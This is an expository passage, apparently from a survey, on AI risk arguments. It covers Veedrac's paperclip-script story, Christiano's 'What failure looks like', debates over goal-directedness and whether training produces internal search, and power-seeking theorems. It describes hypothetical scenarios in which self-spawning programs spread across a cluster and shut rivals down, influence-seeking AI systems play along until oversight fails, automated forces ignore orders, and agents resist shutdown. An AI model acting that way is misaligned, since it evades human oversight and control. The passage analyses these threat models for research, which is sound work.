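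The owner reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had. The script might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders. In the worst case, one run of the model outputs a suggestion to coordinate the runs better by telling later ones how much time is left. This requires changing the parent script, so another run writes a new version, which also prompts the model for ways to improve the script. Programs spread across the owner's computing cluster, many duplicating each other's work. One branch then starts saving its results in a database, becomes much better organized than the others, and shuts them down. By now a persistent and competent system is pursuing paperclips, and the model itself hasn't changed since the owner's first question.

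Veedrac contrasts this with Yudkowsky's view that search over possible futures is central to the danger. In the story, search happens only during training and as a consequence of what the model writes. But listing ideas for reaching a goal and choosing among them is search, so the finished system does search, though not inside a forward pass. Veedrac also grants that the model had some idea of what the script would bring about, so a little planning may have happened inside the network too.

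The main objection in the comments was that Veedrac separates agency too cleanly from the ability to find good solutions. Carrying out a plan requires thinking too, so on this view it is misleading to treat agency as a thin layer added to an intelligence that comes first. Veedrac replied that the programs in the story request each action as they need it, and that thinking of a good next action is different from being the system that takes it.

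This is a fair reply about the story's structure, but the objection points to a weakness in the story's assumptions. Veedrac stipulates that in each run, a pile of hacks can understand an unfamiliar situation from a short description, see what is going wrong and write working code to fix it, all in ten seconds' worth of thought. If it can't, the model would have to do a fair amount of planning itself, and the story would no longer separate dangerous competence from internal search.

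Another commenter objected that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. Measuring a plank to the nearest atom might take dangerous equipment, but the answer is only a number. Veedrac replied that a length is safe because it leaves so little room for surprises, unlike a request for the best way to get something done in the world. Banning self-reference wouldn't help much either, because a model forbidden to suggest scripts that call itself can suggest one that calls someone else's model.

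The story is somewhat encouraging for supervision. The owner avoids disaster by reading a few lines of code, even though an engineer who searched the weights for a goal of making paperclips would find nothing. This only works if somebody reads the code before it runs. One commenter predicted that someone would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button, and developers have since built many such tools.

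### A catastrophe with no single planner

Veedrac's story ends with one system in charge. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a loss of control that doesn't need one.

Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals that are easy to measure and how well they can achieve goals that aren't. For example, if you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or you can build a good model of Bob and search for actions that would win his vote. Neither method will help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can measure success at that over a short period. In his scenario, companies would increasingly profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people would notice and improve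 the measures. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would have to find them by trial and error, using yet another measurable target. People would gradually lose the ability to steer society, possibly without ever agreeing that anything had gone wrong.

Trying messages and keeping the ones that work doesn't require a planner inside any model. Similarly, if somebody recomputes the small grid's table each time a wall moves, the piece keeps reaching c1 even though the table does no planning. Continued training and selection can thus supply much of the adaptability that a planner would, so long as feedback comes quickly and little is lost when an attempt fails. They are much less suited to finding a strategy that has to work the first time, such as a coup.

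This gradual version is probably the clearest case of a catastrophe argument that doesn't require search in any of the three senses. But it relies heavily on claims about institutions, in particular that measures will go wrong faster than people can fix them. Christiano says the process would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying for some time, which makes it hard to know what evidence would count against the prediction.

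The other half of Christiano's essay is about patterns that expand their own influence, as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. These patterns tend to spread unless something suppresses them. A policy that seeks influence would also score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to get influence. Later, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems might fail, followed by others, until nobody can recover control. Control could also be lost without a visible breakdown. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

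Christiano writes that the concern holds whether the reasoning happens in one computer or in "a whole economy of interacting agents". In either case, his influence-seekers still reason. They understand the world well, play along while that serves them, and stop when their incentives change. His argument therefore doesn't require a single planner, but it may still require planning. A selection process could spread influence-seeking habits without planning, as evolution did with weeds, but weeds don't delay their spread until people can no longer recover from it. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals would lead to seeking influence, which makes it more likely. But training modifies policies gradually, so it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

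### Whether behaviour can define the danger

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness should be defined by behaviour. We care about it because it helps predict whether a system will be safe and whether it will be competitive, and both depend only on what the system does. On Shimi's view, two systems that would behave identically in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a little man making the decisions. Looking inside is still useful, because nobody ever sees a system's behaviour in every environment, and its code may help predict what it would do in the others. By Shimi's standard, the small table and A* are not equivalent, because they behave differently once the wall moves.

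One critic compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps you predict whether they will punch you, but one of two equally angry people may be less dangerous because he is tired and goes to bed. Defining anger by behaviour would also work poorly, because people can pretend to be angry. Shimi conceded that this probably defeated his argument from prediction, but he kept his conclusion. If you only want to know whether someone will punch you, it doesn't matter whether their anger is real or a pretence that would lead to the same acts in every situation.

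The critic answered that identical behaviour in every situation is too unlikely a case to base concepts on. Two generally intelligent systems of finite size wouldn't behave identically everywhere unless they were thinking in much the same way. AlphaGo is a more realistic example, because its position-evaluation network is very good at Go even without the tree search. Observers would struggle to tell from their games that this network and the full system were doing different things, but knowing that only the full system searches helps predict how each will handle positions nobody has seen it play.

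Shimi seems right about what makes a system dangerous, and the critic seems right about how people could detect the danger in time. People deciding whether to release a system have seen only a sample of its behaviour, and what they should infer about the rest of its behaviour depends on what produced that sample. Another commenter thought the discussion overemphasised goals, since AI could be dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are, by making large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop.

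In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard deny that either approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. They examine a behavioural measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well one can predict its actions by assuming that it is optimizing some quantity. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. But if there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as the best possible pursuit of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard think problems like this are easy to fix.

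They worry more about what exactly the goal is. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it may or may not settle for cheese tomorrow. Its behaviour so far could fit all of these. The problem gets harder if a second mouse competes with the first, because each one's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the work of calculating it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

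Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not help identify its goal, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about capable AI systems, because sorting data points is a goal only in a minimal sense. The weights also completely determine what each network does, so the classifiers may have missed information that was there. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have distinguished them better.

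Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI agents in realistic simulations and watching what they do, without trying to detect goals. This suits outcome-based arguments quite well, because they need predictions about what a system will bring about and don't need an objective score for how much it wants something. We can predict that a thermostat will keep a house warm without settling whether it has a goal. But ambiguity about goals makes behaviour harder to predict when circumstances change. The aliens watching early hominids could have recorded their behaviour for a hundred thousand years without learning what people would do once they had birth control.

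### How far a lookup table could go

Shimi's comparison between a table and a little man has a well-known precedent in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers writing out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps basing those replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores all the conversations. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

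Block considers the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. By one rough estimate, there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation might use 100 of them, which makes $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ conversations. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. An argument about AI risk concerns machines that somebody might build, so there the size is enough to rule this one out.

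A lookup table can't handle even much simpler tasks. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and one of 10 obstacles comes up at each step. The table would have to cover $10^{100}$ possible sequences of obstacles. A machine filling in a trillion entries a second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4 \times 10^{29}$ of them. A training run could also cover only a tiny fraction of the sequences. A system that succeeds on nearly all of them, including ones nobody chose in advance, must therefore contain some compact mechanism that treats many of them alike.

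The same count rules out comparing every plan, as one of Wentworth's commenters observed. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the AI pioneers whom Block quotes, held that the task of intelligence is to avert this sort of explosion in the number of possibilities. A planner therefore needs shortcuts, many of which it presumably learned.

A compact mechanism also doesn't have to search. If the right response to each obstacle depends only on that obstacle, ten rules cover all $10^{100}$ sequences without anyone working out consequences. Some rules work even when the obstacles form a larger pattern. For example, a person who keeps one hand on the wall will get from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary.

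Block also describes a computer that predicts what you would do by calculating the motion of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it doesn't need a table of cases. If you were planning a robbery, an accurate simulation of you would presumably reproduce the planning, even though the computer itself isn't choosing among actions to reach a goal. Language models learn largely by predicting what people write, which raises a similar question about whether they reproduce the writers' planning. A commenter on Soares's post conjectured that the simplest simulator of a planner always contains something equivalent to a planner, but didn't offer a proof.

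Rules do worst when a choice made now affects what will work later, such as when an agent has one key and two locked doors, or a budget it can spend only once. The number of rules needed may then grow almost as fast as the number of possible sequences of choices, making it more efficient to work out consequences when making each choice. Soares's own examples, large engineering projects and books with foreshadowing, seem to have many such dependencies. This gives some reason to think that a system capable of such work would search somewhere, though the search could just as well happen in its written reasoning or the program around it as in a forward pass.

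## Whether training favours general search or many heuristics

Developers don't decide whether a network will search or follow learned rules, and gradient descent might produce either. In August 2022, several alignment researchers argued on the forum LessWrong about which one training favours, and soon found that they also disagreed about what "search" means.

### A goal in, a plan out

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, complained that many people hear "search" and picture a program that generates whole plans, throws out the bad ones and repeats. They conclude that training won't produce search, because such a program would be too slow for most real problems. Wentworth agreed that it would be slow, but thought that neither people nor standard search algorithms work this way.

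Someone planning a trip to the grocery store narrows down the options step by step instead of imagining a thousand complete trips. They have a dozen shops to choose from but little free time, so they look for a free slot first and choose a shop later. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the end of the day would be best. Each of these thoughts rules out a huge number of plans at once. Similarly, a route-finding program plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding ways to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, and building on those instead of comparing complete routes.

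Wentworth defined general-purpose search only by its input, a goal, and its output, a plan. Someone checking whether the procedure works would evaluate the consequences of its plans, but the procedure itself doesn't have to evaluate complete plans one by one. It also doesn't have to solve every possible problem.

A fast search needs hints about where to look, and hints tend to be specialised. For example, distance to the destination helps with driving but not with moderating an online argument. If every new goal needed its own hints, general search would be impractical. Wentworth's main answer is that there are general methods for producing hints. The best understood is problem relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem, and using the solution as a guide to the original.

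In a maze, the walls are the constraints to drop. Suppose the exit is three squares east and four squares north of the start, which has one opening to the east and one to the north. Without walls, the shortest way out is a straight line of length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. A step east leaves a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{2^2+4^2}\approx 4.5$, and a step north leaves $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx 4.2$, so the search tries north first and returns to the eastern opening if north is a dead end. Removing walls never makes the shortest route longer, so the estimate never exceeds the true distance, which is why A* can use it and still find the shortest route. For a different exit, the program puts new coordinates into the same formula. The estimate $h$ on the small grid came from the same method, using the number of moves instead of the straight-line distance.

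Wentworth also argued that many heuristics depend on the environment but hardly on the goal. For example, if your time is scarce, "find a free slot first" is good advice for planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. Wentworth's first reason is that the same constraints, such as laws, money and travel times, limit most of what a person might try to do. The second is that distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through a few summary quantities, so steering those quantities helps with many goals.

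Wentworth borrows an argument from Hubinger and colleagues that training would favour general search because it is compact. Suppose a network has ten adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1. If a behaviour depends on only three of them, the other seven can take any value, so $2^7=128$ settings of the network produce it. If a behaviour depends on eight, only $2^2=4$ settings do. Someone choosing settings at random would get the first behaviour 32 times as often. When training covers varied tasks, one general procedure should need fewer numbers than a separate procedure for each task, so training should be more likely to find it.

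Recursion strengthens the case for a retargetable procedure in particular. A program looking for a route to Seattle can call itself to look for a route to Sacramento, but only if it accepts new goals. So a system with a single final goal would still benefit from being able to search for ways to reach other goals. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that agents often face situations for which they can't have memorized a response. If failure is fatal, selection favours generality directly, whether or not it is compact. Wentworth called this a very important point that the post had missed. This argument also depends least on claims about compactness, although flexible rules might provide some of the same generality.

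### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes pointing a model's internal search at the model's own concept of a suitable target. Engineers would locate the concept and the search process, then rewire the search or set its input. The proposal requires that the model contain a search process. It also requires some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly that different minds learning about the same world form many of the same concepts.

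Wentworth expected the method to be messier in practice. Engineers would probably have to express the target in terms of the model's own concepts, because the model might not already have a single suitable one. They might also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming, so that the system did not become misaligned before they intervened. He would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

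In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth described translating reliably between a network's concepts and human ones as a central obstacle. Researchers often pick a unit that is easy to measure, such as a single neuron, and assume that the network uses it to represent concepts. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) adds that a network's concepts for the things we care about may be very fuzzy. *The Plan* (2025) still proposes retargeting the search. Most of the work it describes is about how concepts form, so the assumption that there will be a search process to retarget still rests largely on the arguments of 2022.

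### The cost of searching

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputed the argument from compactness. The usual measure of a program's simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. It ignores running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably close to the shortest sorting program. At a billion shuffles a second, it would need far longer than the age of the universe to sort thirty items.

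People write short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. A neural network is instead limited by computation and memory. It might have at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to give the best approximate answers within those limits. Using computation to compare plans leaves less for a better learned policy. Vendrov thought that gradient descent favours short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to outweigh this disadvantage.

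Vendrov allowed exceptions. Randomized mazes have few regularities to exploit, so search may carry little or no penalty, and a preference for simplicity could be decisive. In evolution, the usual precedent for mesa-optimization, designs had to fit into a genome, a bottleneck that current training lacks. The argument also doesn't cover control, such as when a thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference.

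Part of the disagreement was about what "search" means. Vendrov counted a process as search if it evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best. A* easily qualified, but a person who considers a few dozen options and otherwise relies on analogy was "not very search-like". Wentworth called this brute-force search and said that more advanced methods rely relatively little on it. Another commenter objected that Wentworth's own definition was far too broad, since it seemed to include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. This rules out a lookup table for a small grid, though in principle a large enough table could still meet the definition.

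After reading Wentworth's longer case, Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for producing hints was a strong argument that training would select for something like A*, despite the extra computation. But Vendrov thought recursion favoured search only in networks that can loop. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes information up through its layers and can't send it back down within a forward pass. As *Searching for Search* (2022) points out, such a network has to relearn a subroutine in each place it is used, so a loop that is compact in an ordinary program may take up much more space in a transformer.

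### What training treats as simple

Vendrov also still rejected the claim that training favours short descriptions. Vendrov argued that networks generalise because developers use weight decay, which repeatedly shrinks the numbers in a network (its weights) slightly during training. This favours a small L2 norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Lucius Bushnaq replied that there were hints in some unpublished mathematics that a small norm and a short description might be roughly the same thing. Vendrov said that this would "definitely" be a crux.

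Vendrov and Bushnaq also disagreed about the volume argument. Vendrov asked why developers can't shrink GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of ten or a hundred if compact behaviours fill most of the space of settings. Vendrov said they had managed a factor of perhaps two before performance fell sharply. Bushnaq thought that half the directions being free would already be a lot. The free directions might also be combinations of many parameters, so that developers couldn't exploit them by deleting parameters one at a time.

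Later theory gives each side something. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a close relative of Bushnaq's suggestion for networks that apply the same layers in a loop, have a growing memory, and store each weight to a fixed precision $\delta$. Let $N(f)$ be the smallest possible value of $\sum_i |\theta_i/\delta|^p$ among such networks that compute the function $f$, where the $\theta_i$ are a network's weights. With $p=2$, this is the square of the L2 norm, in units set by the precision. If $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, then

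$$\frac{N(f)\,\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)}\ \longrightarrow\ 1\quad\text{as } K(f)\to\infty.$$

For these networks, then, keeping the weights as small as possible does favour functions with short programs.

The theorem gives the case for search only limited support, because it is about the best possible network and doesn't establish that training finds it. It also doesn't answer Vendrov's objection about a fixed computing budget, because $K(f)$ ignores running time. Nor does it support the volume argument. Musat also considered very large networks with independent random weights, and found that either almost none of them have small norms or almost all of them never produce any output.

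Networks without loops may favour a different kind of simplicity. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks, a common design with a fixed series of layers. Minimising a certain weighted sum of their parameters amounts to finding a circuit that fits the data with close to the fewest nodes. A circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate copy of a step each time the step is repeated. Suppose checking a plan takes 1,000 operations. A program can check 1,000 plans with one copy of the checking code and a loop, while a straightforward circuit needs 1,000 copies, or a million operations. If training favours this kind of simplicity, Vendrov's point about how much computation search takes becomes a point about compactness as well.

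Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, come closer to the volume argument. They note that picking network settings at random until they fit the data is more likely to produce the equivalent of a narrow network. Narrow networks are closely related to short programs, but they are not the same. It remains open whether the preference extends to all short programs, or what it implies for practical training.

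In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested how much volume explains, using small image classifiers with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$. With training sets of 30, 300 and 600 pictures, they estimated how well the weight settings that fit every training picture classify new ones. Networks trained by gradient descent generally did better than typical settings of this kind, but their advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew. So volume may explain more when there is more data, at least for recognising digits and clothes, which did not require the networks to plan.

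A short description doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a solution, either. One example is the task of deciding whether a 50-bit string has an odd number of ones in ten particular positions. A one-line program can do this if the positions are known. But if all strings are equally common, a guess with nine positions right and one wrong does no better than chance, so training has almost no partial success to build on. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews research on problems like this, called parities. Networks can learn them from suitably uneven inputs, but transformers fail on some noisy data sets because they are so strongly biased towards simple functions.

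A commenter on *The Plan* (2025) generalised from parities, arguing that if a solution has 1,000 parts that do nothing useful until all are in place, gradient descent needs something like $e^{1000c}$ steps to find it, where $c$ is a constant. If training can assemble the solution in pieces of at most 50 parts, and each piece improves the score a little, it needs around $e^{50c}$ steps. The commenter had not worked this out properly, but the argument suggests a reason to expect heuristics, since each new rule can be useful by itself. Search might also be learned in useful pieces, because looking one move ahead already helps, and looking two ahead helps more.

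So a preference for simplicity isn't enough reason to expect search. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues more broadly that identifying a bias towards simplicity can only be a starting point for explaining why networks generalise. Simplicity could mean having a short program, having a small circuit or being easy to learn in stages, and these can favour different mechanisms for the same task.

### Changing the goal without changing everything else

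In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah gave a low prior probability to the claim that capable systems contain a retargetable search process, because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works. Shah found the arguments for it too weak to change that probability much. Shah also made the compute argument about $10^{15}$ operations and $10^{100}$ plans. Even at one operation per plan, a model could look at only one plan in every $10^{85}$.

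*Searching for Search* offers a way to measure optimisation, in which picking one solution from $2^N$ candidates counts as $N$ bits. By this measure, picking one plan from $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits. A model that compares a million proposals and keeps the best supplies only about 20 of those bits. The other 312 must come from whatever generated the proposals. This is why Shah doubted that retargeting would be enough.

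Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be assuming brute-force search. If the $10^{100}$ plans come from ten options at each of 100 steps, and the steps fall into 50 pairs that don't affect each other, a planner can compare the 100 combinations for each pair separately, for a total of 5,000 comparisons. Real problems rarely split so neatly, but Wentworth told another commenter that generating and discarding candidates is fine for small subproblems, and that most of the work goes into reducing the big problem to small ones.

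Shah knew about A* but thought it would be a poor candidate for retargeting, because engineers would have to change its heuristic along with its goal. Wentworth answered that relaxing a problem's constraints can generate a new heuristic automatically. Shah then asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind. In the first, the whole system would be an A* search with one permanent goal, and Shah asked why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. In the second, the system would formulate subgoals and pass them to a search subroutine.

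Wentworth meant roughly the design with a subroutine, in which some part of the system decides what to search for next. Shah asked whether the proposal was to replace that part with a fixed concept, such as the user's intention. Shah also asked why, if this wouldn't cripple the system, gradient descent hadn't already done the same with the concept of reward.

Wentworth answered that the system has to keep setting new targets, because it solves problems by calling the search process on subproblems. He said engineers should change only the "outermost call", which in the driving example is the request for a route to Seattle. If they replace Seattle with Denver, the program will choose new places to pass through and search for routes to them, without anyone editing the inner searches.

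Shah conceded that this was a plausible design for a trained network, saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, and agreed that the efficiency argument didn't clearly apply. Shah still expected real systems to be much more tuned to the domains they trained on, with search playing a more cursory role. Wentworth had shown that a retargetable design could be efficient, but not that training would produce one, and had not addressed the low prior.

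Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to show how much of a search program's skill can be specific to its goal. Stockfish's search through possible moves could serve other goals, but the program is fast because it has specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. If you wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible, those judgements and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good shortcuts for keeping pawns would probably take a new learning process. The commenter thought such shortcuts multiply a system's speed, so general algorithms often can't compete.

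Wentworth again replied that such specialised systems wouldn't be generally intelligent. A participant suggested that retargeted systems might not need to be especially efficient if engineers could retarget all the AI systems that mattered. The commenter answered that the efficiency gap could be like the one between modern deep learning and the older methods it replaced, in which case anyone who used a retargeted system would lose out under even moderate competition.

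The Stockfish example limits Wentworth's claim that hints depend mainly on the environment. The rules of chess stay the same when the goal changes, so knowledge of legal moves carries over, but knowledge of which positions win does not. Stockfish's developers also had no reason to make its shortcuts general, because they only wanted it to win. Mechanisms that serve many goals are more useful in a model trained on thousands of different tasks. Wentworth's argument is therefore probably strongest for language models, although Vendrov's objection fully applies to them because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

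### Heuristics that borrow from search

Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues, in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, think it is a mistake to look for a search module cleanly separated from the rest of the network. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to work through variations and relies on instinct, but years of careful calculation shaped that instinct, so the move approximates what a search would have found.

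Hobbhahn and colleagues expect today's networks to contain "a complicated stack of heuristics" that takes elements from several search procedures. In a transformer, one layer might narrow down the options and the next might compute something about those that remain. Each layer adds its results to a shared set of activations called the residual stream, so a later layer could evaluate an option that an earlier layer produced. But a network that spent each layer on one step of a textbook tree search would probably do worse than one that used heuristics. Hobbhahn and colleagues mention that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, plays better than the best humans even without its tree search. The network might be simulating moves or might just have very good heuristics, so they don't treat this as proof of internal search.

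On this view, no sharp line separates models that search from models that don't. Larger models would gradually get better at searching, and the ability to make long-term plans would matter most for safety. Hobbhahn and colleagues find this gradual improvement encouraging because it would give researchers time to study weak forms of search. But they doubt that small networks can teach us much about large ones. Studying how a toy network plays chess to learn how a future model would plan a takeover might be like studying how babies plan hand movements to learn how adults would plan one.

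A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* doubted that repeating a search step would take up too much of a network's capacity. If a network can do many computations at once in the same layer, it may have room for a copy of the step in every layer, especially if the step helps with many kinds of tasks. The commenter also cited a 2022 experiment by Garg and colleagues in which a 12-layer transformer was given examples of inputs and outputs from a small neural network and had to predict further outputs. It did about as well as a network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. This is behavioural evidence for a fairly general learning procedure inside a forward pass.

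*Searching for Search* treats the meaning of "search" as less settled. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues works for standard examples like A*, but the general category is unclear. An image classifier also narrows a huge number of possibilities to one answer, layer by layer, but hardly anyone who worries about internal search means that. A capable network might also search over something other than actions. A chess player can begin with the threats that any good plan must deal with, and a network that did the same might never represent a list of candidate moves.

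Compression would make such a process even harder to detect. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices because they group pieces into familiar patterns, and this advantage disappears with random positions. A network that used similar patterns would represent candidates in its own terms, and *Searching for Search* warns that researchers may struggle to distinguish these representations from noise.

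### What experiments should find

The positions lead to different expectations about what is inside a trained network, but only Hobbhahn and colleagues stated theirs as testable predictions.

| Position | Expected finding | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | A reusable search module that takes an explicit objective and also handles subproblems | Separate machinery for each kind of goal, even after varied training |
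| Vendrov | Mostly direct mappings from situations to actions, with search possible in randomized mazes | Comparison of many candidates on tasks where good shortcuts exist |
| Shah | Mechanisms tuned to the training domains, with search in a minor role | A search process that works well for goals far from training |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | Heuristics with elements of search, and different circuits for chess and Go | A standard search or optimisation algorithm running in the weights |

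The sceptics disagree about mazes. Vendrov thought randomized mazes might produce real search, while Hobbhahn and colleagues expected heuristics there too. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expected heuristics for the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The textbook method, dynamic programming, finds the best value for each smaller limit and uses those results to solve for larger ones. A commenter expected a network with more layers than the maximum weight to learn this method. One of the post's authors replied that finding it would change their view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

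Wentworth thought a system's abilities might grow rapidly once it acquired general-purpose search, especially if it had already learned many heuristics that the search could use. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected internal search to strengthen gradually as models grew, though they allowed for sudden jumps in related behaviour. Researchers could test these views by examining the same network at many points during training, but they would need a reliable way to recognise search while it was still weak.

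*Searching for Search* explains why that is difficult. A probe that seems to detect whether the king is safe might instead be detecting how many pieces are on the board, since the two are often correlated. Intervening on the network helps, but it is hard to change its representation of the king's safety without changing many related things. If a probe finds no candidate moves, the network may not represent any, or it may represent them in a form the probe can't detect.

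## Theorems that infer power-seeking or world models from behaviour

Because probes can miss a search process, some researchers have tried to prove properties of AI systems without looking inside them. Two of the resulting theorems do not assume search. According to one, a wide range of decision procedures tend to keep their options open, and according to the other, any sufficiently capable agent has learned how its environment works.

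### Counting goals in Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider a moment in the video game Pac-Man when the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and eat either a cherry or an apple. Let the set $A$ contain the ghost outcome and the set $B$ contain the two fruit outcomes. A decision rule is a function $p(X\mid\theta)$ that gives the probability of an outcome in $X$ when the rule's parameter is $\theta$. In the simplest version, $\theta$ lists a utility for each of the three outcomes, and the rule picks the outcome with the highest utility.

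Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. The six ways to assign them to the three outcomes make up the orbit of $\theta$. The table also includes an anti-optimal rule, which picks the outcome with the lowest utility.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Highest utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | ghost |
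| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | ghost |

Both rules lead to survival in four of the six cases. The proportion is two thirds because there are two fruits and one ghost, so it doesn't depend on how reliably a rule picks high-value outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli call a rule simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ reverses every preference for $A$:

$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\ \Longrightarrow\ p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

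For the utility maximiser, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's does this. So in every orbit, at least as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$. If $n$ permutations each reverse the preference, and no two of them ever lead to the same parameter, at least $n$ times as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the table, swapping the ghost with the cherry or with the apple turns the two rows where the maximiser dies into four different rows where it survives, so $n=2$.

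The theorem also covers rules that don't involve utility. Suppose $\theta$ is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if $\theta$ is 1 and survives otherwise. This rule is retargetable, and five of the six values of $\theta$ lead to survival, although a six-entry table could implement it. A rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its parameter never changes its choice.

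### Which outcomes a system can reach

The conclusion depends on what the parameter assigns rewards to. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that all of them lead to death except climbing down a ladder. If the parameter assigns a reward to each action, four fifths of the permutations favour an action that kills the player. If it assigns rewards to situations later in the game, most permutations favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over immediate actions less worrying, but also less useful.

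A learning algorithm needs some competence before changing its reward can retarget it toward distant outcomes. DQN, an older algorithm, can't train a player to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever the reward, so changing the reward can't retarget it to other rooms. A better algorithm might find both the key in the first room and the sword further on. It would then train a player that stays in the first room if keys earn more reward, or one that leaves for the sword if the rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

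In this example, the training process is retargetable, but the trained player could still be a bundle of heuristics. Similarly, someone could recompute the small grid's table for a new goal, even though the finished table serves only one goal. Wentworth, by contrast, proposes retargeting a search inside a finished network.

### From most goals to the goal that training produces

Thorstad points out that developers don't pick a reward function by shuffling utilities at random. Thorstad was criticising an earlier theorem, which Turner and other colleagues published in 2021 and which covers only optimal behaviour, but expects many of the criticisms to apply to its successors. An agent acts on the values it has, so if those values favour shutting down, it will shut down, even if most permutations of them would favour staying on. The permutations matter only if training could easily have produced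 one of them instead, and the theorem gives no reason to think so.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose a designer replaces the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most permutations favour entering it. Similarly, if we count death by a red, a pink and a blue ghost in Pac-Man as three separate outcomes, a death has the highest utility in three fifths of the permutations.

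One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but accepting it means dropping the assumption that made the original count favour survival. Either way, the fraction of permutations that favour survival is not the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown.

These theorems also define power-seeking as heading for states from which an agent could achieve a wide range of goals, which is weaker than seeking power over people. Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow arguing that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney, who gives a more general formal account of instrumental convergence, expects such results to predict behaviour better when agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

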